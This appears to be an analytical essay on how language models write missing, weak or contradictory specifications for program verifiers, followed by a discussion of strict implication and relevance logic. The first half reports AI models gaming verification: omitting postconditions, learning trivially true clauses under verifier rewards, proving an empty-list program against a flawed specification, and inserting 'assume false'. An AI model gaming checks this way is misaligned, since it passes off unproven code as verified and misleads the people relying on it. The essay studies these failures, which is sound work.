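Dafny accepted nearly every program on HumanEval, and about 19 in 20 of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny still proved some useful properties of those programs, such as termination, but it did not prove that they compute the right answer, because nothing specified what the right answer was.

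The likely reason is that the model copied the format of the example program in its prompt, which has no postcondition. The example instead lists expected results in "expect" statements, which Dafny assumes during the proof and tests only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues see the defect in reporting "99.1% verified" as if it measured correctness, not in the original method, which did what its designers described. They also note that they did not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

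The 1.9% figure needs more care than the 5.3% figure. Vempaty and colleagues say that a missing reference to the specification file does not prove that a specification is vacuous. A postcondition such as "the result is twice x" may be right, yet it fails their test because it uses no named definition. A predicate defined as "true" passes the test but requires nothing. Their test measures whether a program follows a convention, so the share of accepted programs with a useful specification on HumanEval could be anything up to 5.3%.

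Developers also face little pressure to ask for more. In the same experiments, programs with a postcondition passed ordinary tests less often than programs without one, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval. The comparison includes only 86 programs with a postcondition, and those may have been written for harder problems. But someone who ranks methods by tests passed and programs verified would see no benefit in postconditions.

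### Specifications that accept wrong outputs

A weak specification is harder to recognize, because it can look complete. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications in three verification languages and asked language models to write programs that provably meet them. One task was to sort a list of numbers and remove the duplicates. Its specification, which came from an earlier collection, has two parts:

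- For every number x, x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result.
- The result is in ascending order.

A model submitted a program that always returns the empty list, along with a sound proof that it meets its specification. The specification requires the result to be sorted and to contain a number x if and only if x occurs exactly once in the result. An empty list is sorted, and because it contains no numbers, both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every x, so the program satisfies both requirements.

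The specification requires each number in the result to come from the input and not to repeat, but it doesn't require each number in the input to appear in the result. The example in the task's comment has six distinct numbers in the input. Any selection of those six, in ascending order, meets the specification, so 64 outputs pass and only one of them is correct.

Another task in the same collection is to compute the convolution of two arrays, a standard operation in signal processing, but its specification covers only the length of the output. Some weaknesses arose in translation. In one case, the original specification left several helper functions undefined, and the model that translated it into Verus replaced them with placeholders, so the function that should check whether an input is valid returns "true" for every input.

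To estimate how common this is, Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The sample is small and includes only tasks that a model had solved. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably overrepresented.

Vempaty and colleagues used hidden tests to study a larger sample. They built a second system that rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification file. On two collections of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed the tests. Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests themselves could produce the same failures, and the researchers don't report how many failures each caused. They also took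 1,316 programs from the second collection that had passed both the verifier and the tests, and checked their specifications more directly, partly by running each postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs. Only 535 (41%) passed every check, so many apparently correct programs had faulty specifications.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested specifications without programs. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and asked models to write a precondition and a postcondition for each. They made these specifications executable so that they could run them on concrete cases. The cases came from the site's official tests and from "hacks", inputs that competitors write to break each other's solutions. The hacks supplied most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs. A specification had to accept every valid case and reject every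 invalid one.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.1%, and three open-weight models solved between 21.5% and 25.5%. Many of the weaker models' failures were specifications that did not compile.

Some specifications were wrong only because they accepted too much. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted all the valid cases for 76.6% of the problems, so for nearly 19% of the problems its specification accepted everything it should and something it shouldn't. For Gemini this happened on under 5% of the problems. The dangerous specifications are those whose postconditions accept wrong outputs, because they can let a bad program through. In one problem that asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor, a model's postcondition accepted pairs that had one. A precondition that accepts invalid inputs instead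 makes the programmer's task harder, since the program must handle those inputs too.

Writing the specification was often harder for GPT-5.3-Codex than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which the model had written a wrong specification and each input had a single right answer. It solved 153 of them in Python. It was also not good at spotting its own mistakes, approving 49 of the 191 faulty specifications of its own that the researchers asked it to judge.

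Weak specifications seem to arise mostly in the translation from ordinary language to logic. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave three models 303 C functions to verify with VeriFast, a tool for programs that manipulate memory directly. Each function came in three versions, one with its intended behaviour described in English and two with it stated formally. The models could change what they were given, and at least two researchers compared the contract (the precondition and postcondition) in each of the 2,727 outputs with the intended one.

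The contract was equivalent in 87% of cases, stronger in 5%, weaker in 4% and different in some other way in 3%. Of the 116 weaker contracts, 114 came from the English versions. The researchers often disagreed about how to classify these because the English was ambiguous, so the exact number is uncertain, but a difference of 114 to 2 is hard to explain by disagreement. Of the 90 contracts that differed in some other way, 66 did so because the model had duplicated or omitted specifications.

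### What training and testing do to weak specifications

Training a model on a verifier's verdicts encourages it to write weak specifications, since they are easier to prove. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Re:Form*. They trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications to Dafny programs, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. In one version, the model earned a reward whenever its output compiled and verified. In another, its specification also had to be at least as strong as a reference written by Claude, meaning it accepted every input the reference accepted and guaranteed at least as much about the outputs.

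| Model and training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, examples only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 billion, rewarded for verifying | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion, also rewarded for strength | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion, examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14 billion, rewarded for verifying | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion, also rewarded for strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

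With the simple reward, the smallest model's verification rate nearly tripled, but the quality of its specifications hardly changed. It had learned to omit clauses that might fail and add clauses that are always true, such as "500 is at most 5000". Training with the second reward produced fewer verified programs but many more good specifications.

Yan and colleagues then examined 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the second reward. They classed 60 as weak, 51 as unverifiable and only 4 as trivial, such as a postcondition that is just "true". The reward had mostly eliminated trivial specifications, which amount to having no specification, but not weak ones. The figure of 60 may be somewhat high because it includes cases where the comparison with the reference failed for technical reasons.

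The comparison needs a reference specification, which a programmer who wants a new program doesn't have. Tests can be used instead and take less work to write. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) gave models 110 Dafny programs with comments and test cases but no specifications, and had them supply everything Dafny needed for a proof. Dafny checks the test cases without running them. When a test calls a routine, Dafny uses only the routine's postcondition, not its code, so a test that checks for a particular answer fails if the postcondition doesn't determine that answer.

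Their example is binary search, which returns the position of a value in a sorted list, or -1 if the value is absent. A model might write the postcondition "if the returned position lies within the list, the value is at that position". A correct program satisfies this, but so does one that always returns -1 or 1,000. A test that searches a short list and requires the result to be position 0 then fails, because the postcondition allows other answers.

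With up to eight rounds of corrections, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that passed the verifier and the tests for 98.2% of the programs. Without corrections, five attempts were enough for only 57.3%. Specifications that passed may still be weak on inputs that no test covers. But with a few tests per program, a missing postcondition is unlikely to go undetected, which is a large improvement on the results for HumanEval.

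### Where contradictory specifications would appear in these counts

There are therefore figures for missing and weak specifications, but none of these six studies gives any for contradictory ones. Contradictory specifications might be rare, but the way the studies sort their cases would hide most of them.

| Study | Missing specifications | Weak specifications | Treatment of a contradictory precondition | Treatment of a contradictory postcondition |
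|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vempaty and colleagues | Counted | Estimated from tests | Dafny accepts any program | Dafny rejects the program |
| Yan and colleagues | Counted as "trivial" | Counted | Falls under "weak" | Falls under "unverifiable" |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Not separated from weak | Estimated by hand | Could be in the sample of solved tasks | Cannot be in the sample |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Not separated from weak | Measured with tests | Fails along with other preconditions that are too strong | Fails along with other postconditions that are too strong |
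| Fan and colleagues | Grouped with duplicates | Counted | No category of its own | No category of its own |
| Faria and colleagues | Screened out by tests | Screened out by tests | Dafny rejects the test's call | Dafny rejects the program |

Yan and colleagues call a specification weak if the program verifies but the specification falls short of the reference. One of their examples requires humidity and pressure readings to be at least zero, while the reference allows any reading down to -273.15. This precondition is too strong, which makes the specification as a whole too weak. If the precondition were contradictory, the program would still verify and the specification would still fall short of the reference, so the researchers would classify it as weak unless somebody noticed the contradiction.

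Their second reward also has a gap. It tests whether a generated postcondition is strong enough by using Dafny to check whether it implies the reference postcondition. A contradictory postcondition implies everything, so it passes this test, and only the separate requirement that the program verify rules it out. When the researchers trained a model without any reward for verifying, its verification rate fell only modestly, so it cannot have learned to write contradictory postconditions on a large scale.

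One of the clauses that the paper lists as trivially true is contradictory as printed. It requires u + v to differ from u + v for all u ≥ 0 and v > 0. Dafny should reject any program with that postcondition, so this may well be a misprint for "equals". But a reader could easily miss it among the fourteen harmless clauses around it.

Bursuc and colleagues mention that their collection includes inconsistent specifications, which they kept because repairing specifications is part of the work, but they do not say how many. Their manual inspection could not have provided a count, because it covered solved tasks, and no program can solve a task whose postcondition is contradictory for some permitted input. Those tasks look like difficult problems and lower the success rate, while tasks with contradictory preconditions raise it because any program solves them.

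VeriFast's logic makes it easy to write a contradiction by accident, so a separate category for contradictions would have been useful there. A VeriFast precondition lists the memory locations that a function may use, and joining two entries asserts that they are different locations. A precondition that lists the same field of the same record twice therefore requires a location to differ from itself. A researcher could reasonably classify this precondition as "strengthened", because it cannot be satisfied, or as "weakened", because the function then guarantees nothing.

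*Verus-SpecGym* at least allows an upper limit on how many specifications reject everything. A contradictory precondition rejects every input, so it fails every test that consists of a valid input. Gemini's preconditions passed 92.6% of those tests on average. If the average gives each problem equal weight, at most 7.4% of its preconditions could have rejected everything, and the same reasoning gives at most 10.8% for its postconditions. The true numbers are probably far lower, since these limits also include specifications that did not compile or were merely too strict. Each model could also run its specification on three valid examples before submitting it, and a specification that accepts nothing would have failed them. These limits do not cover specifications that contradict themselves only on inputs the tests leave out.

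Faria and colleagues' method is the only one of the six that should routinely stop both kinds of contradiction. Dafny checks each routine's code against its postcondition, so a contradictory postcondition fails. Each test must also satisfy the precondition of the routine it calls, which is impossible if the precondition is contradictory. This works only if the model cannot switch off the checks, so the researchers forbade it to remove test assertions, insert unproved assumptions or disable the check that programs terminate. Without the termination check, a program that runs forever would satisfy even the postcondition "false", because it never returns a wrong result.

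Models sometimes try the most direct method, which is to write "assume false". No situation makes this assumption true, so a program that contains it verifies whatever else it does. Bursuc and colleagues list it among the cheating patterns that their software looks for. Their task files also use it as a placeholder where the model is supposed to write its program, so a file verifies if the model leaves the placeholder in. Their software and Faria and colleagues' instructions are meant to keep such statements out, but neither group reports how often models wrote them.

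Contradictions may in fact have been rarer than weak or missing specifications in generated code, because they need several statements about the same thing, such as an insurer's policy rules or the contracts of a dozen tools. Programming exercises seldom have these. A specification with no clauses cannot contradict itself, and one with a single weak clause rarely does. For longer specifications, the better evidence comes from the warnings Dafny can give about contradictory assumptions in industrial code written by people. If models learn to write fuller specifications, as the second reward in *Re:Form* encourages them to, the share of weak ones should fall, but the specifications will contain more statements that can conflict.

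## Why strict implication does not stop explosion

A set of if-then rules can hide a contradiction because a material conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. C. I. Lewis thought the material conditional described implication poorly for closely related reasons, and devised a stronger conditional, strict implication, to express what follows from what. Strict implication avoids many of the material conditional's odd results. But a contradiction still strictly implies every statement, so strict implication doesn't protect a verifier from explosion.

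### What Lewis wanted

Lewis (1912), in *Implication and the Algebra of Logic*, points out that if "implies" means the material conditional, then of any two statements, at least one implies the other. For example, either "Swift married Stella" implies "there are other universes beyond ours", or the second implies the first, whatever the facts about Swift or other universes. If Swift didn't marry Stella, the first statement is false, so it implies every statement. If he did, it is true, so every statement implies it.

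Lewis's main practical complaint about material implication was that it makes testing a hypothesis by its consequences impossible. A scientist works out what a hypothesis implies and then looks for those facts. But every statement materially implies every true statement, so any fact the scientist observes is a "consequence" of every hypothesis, including the wrong ones.

Lewis traced the problem to the word "or", since "A implies B" in this sense just means "not A, or B". "Either Caesar died or the moon is made of green cheese" is true because Caesar died. But if he had not died, it would not follow that the moon is made of cheese. Lewis wanted "A implies B" to hold only if denying B would commit you to denying A, whatever the facts are.

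### The definition and what it repairs

Lewis and Langford, in *Symbolic Logic*, define "A strictly implies B" to mean that "A and not B" is impossible. With ◇ for "possibly", □ for "necessarily" and → for the material conditional, this is

¬◇(A ∧ ¬B), or equivalently □(A → B).

Logicians now usually explain possibility in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, much like the situations in the definition of classical entailment. A world is accessible from another if it counts as possible there. Gherardi and Orlandelli (2022), in *Non-Normal Super-Strict Implications*, state that "A strictly implies B" is true at a world w if B is true at every world accessible from w where A is true. In other words, no world accessible from w has A true and B false.

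Under strict implication, a statement that merely happens to be false does not imply every other statement. "The moon is made of cheese" doesn't strictly imply "the refund is correct", because in some possible world the moon is made of cheese and the refund is wrong. Likewise, not every statement strictly implies that Caesar died, since he might not have.

### Why a contradiction still implies everything

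For any statement A, no possible world makes both A and "not A" true. So whichever worlds are accessible, none of them makes "A and not A" true and another statement B false. "A and not A" therefore strictly implies B, whatever B is.

Lewis and Langford set out five systems of strict implication, S1 to S5, in order of increasing strength. Explosion holds even in S1, which proves that "A and not A" strictly implies B. *A note concerning the paradoxes of strict implication and Lewis's system SI* (1948) observes that S1 does not prove the general principle that an impossible statement strictly implies everything, but explosion doesn't need that principle. The usual semantics for S2, the system Lewis came to prefer, includes special worlds where every statement counts as possible, even a contradiction. But a contradiction isn't true at any of these worlds, so it still strictly implies everything.

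A verifier would gain nothing by adding a test for strict implication, because it already performs one. If every situation counts as an accessible world, its usual search for a counterexample tests whether the assumptions strictly imply the goal.

One could instead write the rules with strict implication. The account agent's rules would become "an erasure request strictly implies that the agent erases the data" and "a legal hold strictly implies that the agent does not erase the data". A customer with both a request and a hold would still produce a contradiction, because all of Lewis's systems allow the step from "A" and "A strictly implies B" to "B". Any other conditional that allows this step would lead to the same contradiction, and nobody could apply a rule to a case without it.

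### Lewis's defence

Lewis knew that strict implication had its own paradoxes, and he thought they were correct. He meant his four-line proof to show that anyone who accepts a few ordinary steps of reasoning must also accept explosion (*Modern Origins of Modal Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010).

He had published a different argument in 1918, which Mares and Paoli (2019), in *C.I. Lewis, E.J. Nelson, and the Modern Origins of Connexive Logic*, reconstruct and shorten. It relies on a principle called antilogism: if two premises imply a conclusion, then one premise and the denial of the conclusion imply the denial of the other premise. For example, "all refunds need a receipt" and "this is a refund" imply "this needs a receipt". So if this is a refund and doesn't need a receipt, not all refunds need one. The shortened argument has three steps:

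1. "A and not B" strictly implies A. (A conjunction implies each of its parts.)
2. So "A and not A" strictly implies "not not B". (This follows from 1 by antilogism: keep the premise A, deny the conclusion A, and the other premise, "not B", must be false.)
3. So "A and not A" strictly implies B. (The two negations cancel.)

This argument doesn't use "or" at all. Someone who answers the four-line proof by rejecting disjunctive syllogism therefore still has to reject something here.

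Lewis's student E. J. Nelson rejected the first step. He held that "A and B" does not in general imply A, because B may contribute nothing to the conclusion. Bennett replies that this would rule out nearly all the implications we accept. "This is a square" amounts to "this is rectangular and this is equilateral", so on Nelson's view it would not imply "this is rectangular". His view would also be awkward for a verifier, because three rules might imply a goal when the full list of a hundred did not. Adding a harmless rule could then invalidate a proof. Mares and Paoli report that Nelson was less sure of his position by the mid-1930s.

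In an appendix written in 1959, Lewis calls the paradoxes "inescapable" and tries to explain why they still seem wrong. He suggests that saying a conclusion "is to be inferred" sounds like advice to infer it, which would be bad advice when no rational person would assert the premise. On his view, the inference is valid but pointless, and a sensible reasoner who notices the contradiction gives up the premise.

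This is a reasonable defence of explosion as a principle of logical consequence, but it assumes that the reasoner will notice the contradiction and withdraw a premise. A verifier that treats "unsat" as approval has no separate step for doing this.

The paradoxes can affect ordinary factual reasoning, although Lewis also argues that they do not, on the grounds that they arise only when a premise is self-contradictory or a conclusion is logically necessary. He is right about single statements, but premises that are each possibly true can contradict one another when combined. The erasure request, the legal hold and the two rules do, and so do a customer's inconsistent statements in an insurance claim. A verifier combines such premises all the time.

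### "Always, if ... then" in temporal specifications

Engineers already write specifications with a conditional much like Lewis's. Consider "always, if there is a request, the server eventually grants it". In temporal logic this is

□(request → ◇grant),

where □ now means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment from now on". The shared symbols reflect a shared structure. Litak and Visser (2017), in *Lewis meets Brouwer*, list "in all accessible states" and "in all future time instants" among the readings that logicians have given to □. The specification is a material conditional that must hold at every moment the system can reach, just as a strict implication must hold at every accessible world.

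Here is a server with two states and an obvious bug:

| State | Request? | Grant? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | No | No | Idle, Waiting |
| Waiting | Yes | No | Waiting |

The server starts in Idle. Once a request arrives, it moves to Waiting and stays there for ever without granting anything.

Suppose an engineer leaves out "always", so the verifier checks "if there is a request, the server eventually grants it" only at the first moment. The server passes because there is no request at that moment. With "always", the verifier also checks later moments, and the server correctly fails on the run Idle, Waiting, Waiting and so on, which has a request but no grant. Lewis wanted this kind of improvement, where the conditional no longer holds merely because its "if" part happens to be false now.

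Now suppose a firewall blocks all requests, which removes the transition from Idle to Waiting. Idle is the only state the server can reach, so there is never a request and the specification holds. "Always, if there is a request, the server deletes its database" holds too. The bug is still in the code, but the verifier can't find it because no reachable state exposes it.

| Statement to check | Requests can arrive | Firewall blocks requests |
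|---|---|---|
| If there is a request at the first moment, the server eventually grants it | True | True |
| Always, if there is a request, the server eventually grants it | False | True |
| A request strictly implies an eventual grant, with every logically possible world accessible | False | False |

A specification has to be about what this server can do, so its conditional has to range over the moments this server can reach. Lewis's conditional at full strength, which the last row might suggest using, ranges over every logical possibility. It would be false for any server, because a request that nobody grants is always logically possible. The restricted conditional, however, is vacuously true if none of the reachable moments contains a request.

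The firewall example is a case of antecedent failure and involves no contradiction. Contradictory assumptions about the server's environment are worse because they leave the verifier with no moments to check, so even the property "always, false" passes.

### Adding the condition that A is possible

Gherardi and Orlandelli study super-strict implication, a conditional that closes this gap. A super-strictly implies B if A strictly implies B and A is possible. The second condition rules out antecedent failure, so a contradiction super-strictly implies nothing. If "possible" means "true at some reachable moment", the server behind the firewall fails the specification because it can never receive a request.

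The super-strict reading also makes one kind of conflict easier to find. On the material reading, "if the user requests erasure, erase" and "if the user requests erasure, do not erase" are consistent, because both hold if nobody makes a request. On the super-strict reading they contradict each other, so a consistency check finds the conflict before a customer encounters it. The erasure and legal-hold rules still pass the check, because each rule requires only its own "if" part to be possible, not that a request and a hold be possible together.

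Explosion remains because Gherardi and Orlandelli add their conditional to classical logic without removing anything, and they note that every step of Lewis's four-line proof is still valid. The super-strict reading can even make things worse if nobody runs the consistency check, because the two opposite erasure rules now contradict each other for every customer. A verifier that takes them as assumptions will then approve any action, whether or not anyone has requested erasure.

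### Counterfactuals and impossible worlds

Another candidate is the counterfactual conditional, as in "if the customer were to request erasure, the agent would erase the data". On the standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis (not C. I. Lewis), "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true at the closest worlds where A is true, meaning those most similar to the actual world. This suits rules with unstated exceptions. For a customer with no legal hold, the closest world with an erasure request is presumably also one without a hold, so the rule does not cover customers who have both a request and a hold.

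But if a customer actually has both a request and a hold, the actual world is the closest world with either one. Both rules then apply and contradict each other, as they did on the strict reading.

Counterfactuals have their own version of Lewis's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) discusses Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is now known to be impossible with the traditional tools. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians would have been amazed" seems true, and "if Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians would not have been amazed" seems false. But on the standard account both are true, because the "if" part is not true in any possible world.

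Some philosophers respond by adding impossible worlds, including worlds where a contradiction is true. This blocks explosion, provided the worlds relevant to implication include one where "the agent erases the data" and "the agent does not erase the data" are both true and "this payment is approved" is false. That world is a counterexample to the inference from the contradiction to the payment's approval.

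Including the impossible world means giving up Lewis's definition, under which "A implies B" means that A cannot be true without B. The contradiction cannot be true at all, so it cannot be true while the payment is not approved. By Lewis's definition it therefore implies that the payment is approved, but with the impossible world included it does not.

Something else must then determine which impossible worlds count. If every collection of statements counts as a world, some world makes "A and B" true and A false, and almost no inference is valid. A more useful choice is to allow contradictions but keep the ordinary rules for "and" and "or". In a world where the agent both erases and does not erase the data, and this payment is not approved, "the agent erases the data or this payment is approved" is true because its first part is. "The agent does not erase the data" is also true, but "this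 payment is approved" is false. Disjunctive syllogism therefore fails in that world, and a logic that admits such worlds cannot have it as a general rule.

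## How relevance logics block explosion and what they give up

Relevance logicians accept worlds where a contradiction is true and an unrelated statement is false, but relevance logic began with the simpler objection that a contradiction about erasing data has nothing to do with whether a payment is approved. Øgaard (2019), in *Non-Boolean Classical Relevant Logics I*, traces this objection to Wilhelm Ackermann, who in 1956 proposed a conditional that holds only if its two parts are logically connected. The American logicians Alan Ross Anderson and Nuel Belnap tried to make that connection precise with one condition on what the premises and conclusion are about and another on how the proof derives the conclusion from the premises.

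### Shared variables and used premises

Here A ⇒ B stands for the relevant conditional, not the material one. The first condition, variable sharing, is that A ⇒ B can be a theorem only if A and B share at least one propositional variable, or basic statement. "The agent erases the data and does not erase the data ⇒ this payment is approved" can't be a theorem because its two sides share no propositional variable.

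The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* describes variable sharing as necessary but not sufficient for relevance. For example, A ⇒ (B ⇒ A) has A on both sides, yet it expresses one of the material conditional's odd results, that anything implies a true statement. Standefer's *Routes to relevance* (2024) shows that relevance logicians still have to reject it. Substituting q ⇒ q for A and p for B gives (q ⇒ q) ⇒ (p ⇒ (q ⇒ q)). Since q ⇒ q is a theorem, modus ponens (the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B") yields p ⇒ (q ⇒ q), where p shares no variable with q ⇒ q.

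The second condition is that a proof must really use its premises. Anderson and Belnap number every hypothesis and label each line of a proof with the numbers of the hypotheses behind it:

1. There is an erasure request. {1}
2. There is an erasure request ⇒ the agent erases the data. {2}
3. The agent erases the data. {1, 2}

To prove A ⇒ B, one assumes A and derives B, and A's number must appear in B's label. If we add "this payment is approved" to the proof above as hypothesis 3, the label on "the agent erases the data" is still {1, 2}, so the proof doesn't establish that if the payment is approved, the agent erases the data.

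An obvious way to cheat is to join the two statements into "the agent erases the data and this payment is approved", with the label {1, 2, 3}, and then split off the first half, which keeps all three numbers. Anderson and Belnap prevent this by allowing "and" to join only lines with the same label.

The numbering doesn't stop Lewis's proof of explosion, because the proof uses both of its premises, A and "not A". It derives "A or B" from A, then derives B from "A or B" and "not A". Øgaard shows that even classical logic satisfies a formal version of the use condition, because what counts as using a premise depends on which rules one already accepts. Standefer concedes that the condition doesn't pick out a single logic. Classical solvers can also report which premises they used, as an unsatisfiable core. To block explosion, Anderson and Belnap had to reject one of Lewis's steps.

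### Why they reject disjunctive syllogism

MacFarlane's lecture notes *Relevance Logic* (2016) list three ways to block the proof of explosion: reject the step from "A" to "A or B", reject the chaining of valid steps, or reject disjunctive syllogism.

William Parry chose the first. In his logic, a conclusion can mention only what the premises mention, so "A" doesn't entail "A or B" if A doesn't mention B. MacFarlane objects that nothing could be more relevant to "A or B" than A. Parry's rule also causes trouble for definitions. If "spouse" means "husband or wife", then "he is a husband" no longer entails "he is a spouse".

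Anderson and Belnap chose the third because they thought Lewis's proof confuses two senses of "or". They illustrate the stronger sense with a story from Sextus Empiricus about a dog that follows an animal to a three-way fork in the road. The dog sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. Its reasoning is sound because the "or" it relies on supports the conditional "if the animal didn't take either of the first two roads, it took the third". The same goes for someone who knows their keys are in the coat or the car.

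In Lewis's proof, "the agent erases the data or this payment is approved" rests on the erasure alone, which gives no reason to think that the payment would have been approved if the agent had not erased the data. For Anderson and Belnap, neither the weak nor the strong sense of "or" makes both steps of the proof valid. In the weak sense, one true side is enough, so "A or B" follows from A, but they deny that B then follows from "not A". In the strong sense, "A or B" means ¬A ⇒ B, so the last step is modus ponens, but "A or B" no longer follows from A alone.

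In *Some False Laws of Logic*, Plumwood rejects disjunctive syllogism for a reason that doesn't depend on the paradoxes. She argues that its premises are not sufficient for its conclusion because they omit something the inference needs, presumably the assurance that A and its denial aren't both true.

### First-degree entailment

The simplest logic that follows from this is first-degree entailment, or FDE. It covers entailments between statements built with "and", "or" and "not", and has no conditional. According to *40 years of FDE* (Omori and Wansing, 2017), Belnap introduced it in his doctoral dissertation in the late 1950s, and he and J. Michael Dunn published the four-valued version around 1977.

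Belnap had in mind a computer that collects reports from several sources, all fairly reliable but none infallible. Each basic statement has one of four values, depending on whether the sources have reported it as true, false, both or neither. A statement is "at least true" if its value is true or both, and "at least false" if its value is false or both.

Dunn's rules for compound statements are the classical ones, except that they treat truth and falsity separately:

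- "Not A" is at least true if A is at least false, and at least false if A is at least true.
- "A and B" is at least true if both parts are, and at least false if either part is.
- "A or B" is at least true if either part is, and at least false if both parts are.

The tables below follow from these rules, with ∨ for "or".

| A | ¬A |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| both | both |
| neither | neither |
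| false | true |

| A ∧ B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | both | neither | false |
| **A both** | both | both | false | false |
| **A neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **A false** | false | false | false | false |

| A ∨ B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | true | true | true |
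| **A both** | true | both | true | both |
| **A neither** | true | true | neither | neither |
| **A false** | true | both | neither | false |

If one sentence has the value "both" and another has the value "neither", their conjunction (∧) has the value "false". The conjunction is at least false because the first sentence is, and it isn't at least true because the second sentence isn't.

Premises entail a conclusion in FDE if every assignment of values that makes all the premises at least true also makes the conclusion at least true. This is the classical definition with four values in place of two.

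Suppose A has the value "both" and B has the value "false". Then A and ¬A are each at least true and B is not, so explosion fails. "A or B" also has the value "both", so disjunctive syllogism fails on the same assignment.

MacFarlane describes an equivalent test that shows more clearly where disjunctive syllogism goes wrong. Rewrite the premises as a list of cases joined by "or", where each case is a conjunction of basic statements and their negations. For a simple conclusion B, the premises entail B only if B appears in every case. The premises of disjunctive syllogism, (A ∨ B) ∧ ¬A, become

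(A ∧ ¬A) ∨ (B ∧ ¬A).

Disjunctive syllogism infers B from "A or B" and "not A". These premises leave two cases: either A and not-A both hold, or B and not-A both hold. B follows directly in the second case, but in the first it follows only by explosion. Classical logic rules out the first case as impossible. First-degree entailment (FDE) allows it, so disjunctive syllogism is valid in FDE only if explosion is.

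FDE also has no logical truths. If every basic statement has the value "neither", so does every compound statement, including "B or not B". This blocks the other kind of irrelevance, where any premise entails "B or not B".

### The erasure request and the legal hold

FDE has no conditional, so the account agent's two rules have to be material conditionals: "there is no request, or the agent erases the data" and "there is no hold, or the agent does not erase the data". The table gives two assignments, one for a customer with both a request and a hold, and one for a customer with only a request.

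| Statement | Request and hold | Request, no hold |
|---|---|---|
| There is an erasure request | true | both |
| There is a legal hold | true | false |
| The agent erases the data | both | false |
| This payment is approved | false | false |
| There is no request, or the agent erases the data | both | both |
| There is no hold, or the agent does not erase the data | both | true |

In the first column, the facts and both rules are at least true, but "this payment is approved" is false, so it no longer follows from the conflict that the payment is approved.

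The second column shows what is lost. This customer has no legal hold, the rules don't conflict, and the agent should obviously erase the data. But that conclusion doesn't follow. If the sources reported both that there is a request and that there isn't, the facts and rules would again be at least true while "the agent erases the data" would be false. All that follows is "the agent erases the data, or there both is and is not a request". Applying a material conditional to a fact is disjunctive syllogism, so without that inference, rules in this form yield almost no conclusions.

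The logic R, Anderson and Belnap's system of relevant implication, has a conditional that permits modus ponens. If we write the rules as "request ⇒ the agent erases the data" and "hold ⇒ the agent does not erase the data", it correctly follows that the agent erases the data of the customer with only a request. For the customer with both a request and a hold, "the agent erases the data" and "the agent does not erase the data" both follow.

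One can use RM3, a three-valued logic that proves everything R proves, to show that the payment's approval still doesn't follow. Middelburg (2011), in *A Survey of Paraconsistent Logics*, gives its values as true, false and both. A conditional is "true" if its first part is false or its second is true, "both" if each part is "both", and otherwise "false". If the request, the hold and the erasure are "both" and the payment's approval is "false", then the two rules are also "both", so all the premises are at least true and the conclusion is false.

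| Conclusion | Classical logic | FDE, material conditionals | R, relevant conditionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, no hold: the agent erases the data | Follows | Doesn't follow | Follows |
| Request and hold: the agent erases the data | Follows | Doesn't follow | Follows |
| Request and hold: the agent does not erase the data | Follows | Doesn't follow | Follows |
| Request and hold: this payment is approved | Follows | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow |

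The RM3 assignment has to make the request itself "both" because R allows contraposition. "Request ⇒ the agent erases the data" implies "the agent does not erase the data ⇒ no request". The hold establishes that the agent does not erase the data, so R also proves that there was no request and, by the same reasoning, that there was no hold. The contradiction therefore spreads from the action back to the facts of the case, and then to any other rule that depends on them. It reaches only statements that the rules connect to it, but there could be many of these in a large rule base.

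The relevant conditional doesn't suit every "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "everyone in this room owns a dog". In a relevance logic, a material conditional is too weak to express this, because it wouldn't let us infer that a particular person in the room owns a dog. A relevant conditional is too strong, because owning a dog doesn't follow from being in the room. A company's rule about erasure connects a request to an action, so ⇒ seems reasonable there. An assumption like "every fare in this table is at least 100 dollars" is closer to the dog example.

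### What the conditional in R means

Strict implication uses an accessibility relation between two worlds, while Richard Routley and Robert Meyer's semantics for R uses a relation among three. A ⇒ B is true at world a if, for all worlds b and c such that the relation holds among a, b and c in that order, B is true at c whenever A is true at b.

*Ternary relations and relevant semantics* (Meyer, 2004) makes this easier to understand by interpreting the worlds as bodies of statements. The first supplies conditionals, the second supplies facts, and the third contains everything one gets by applying those conditionals to those facts. For instance, a might be the company's rulebook, b a customer's file and c a to-do list. "Request ⇒ erase the data" is true in the rulebook if, whenever the file contains a request, the list includes erasing the data.

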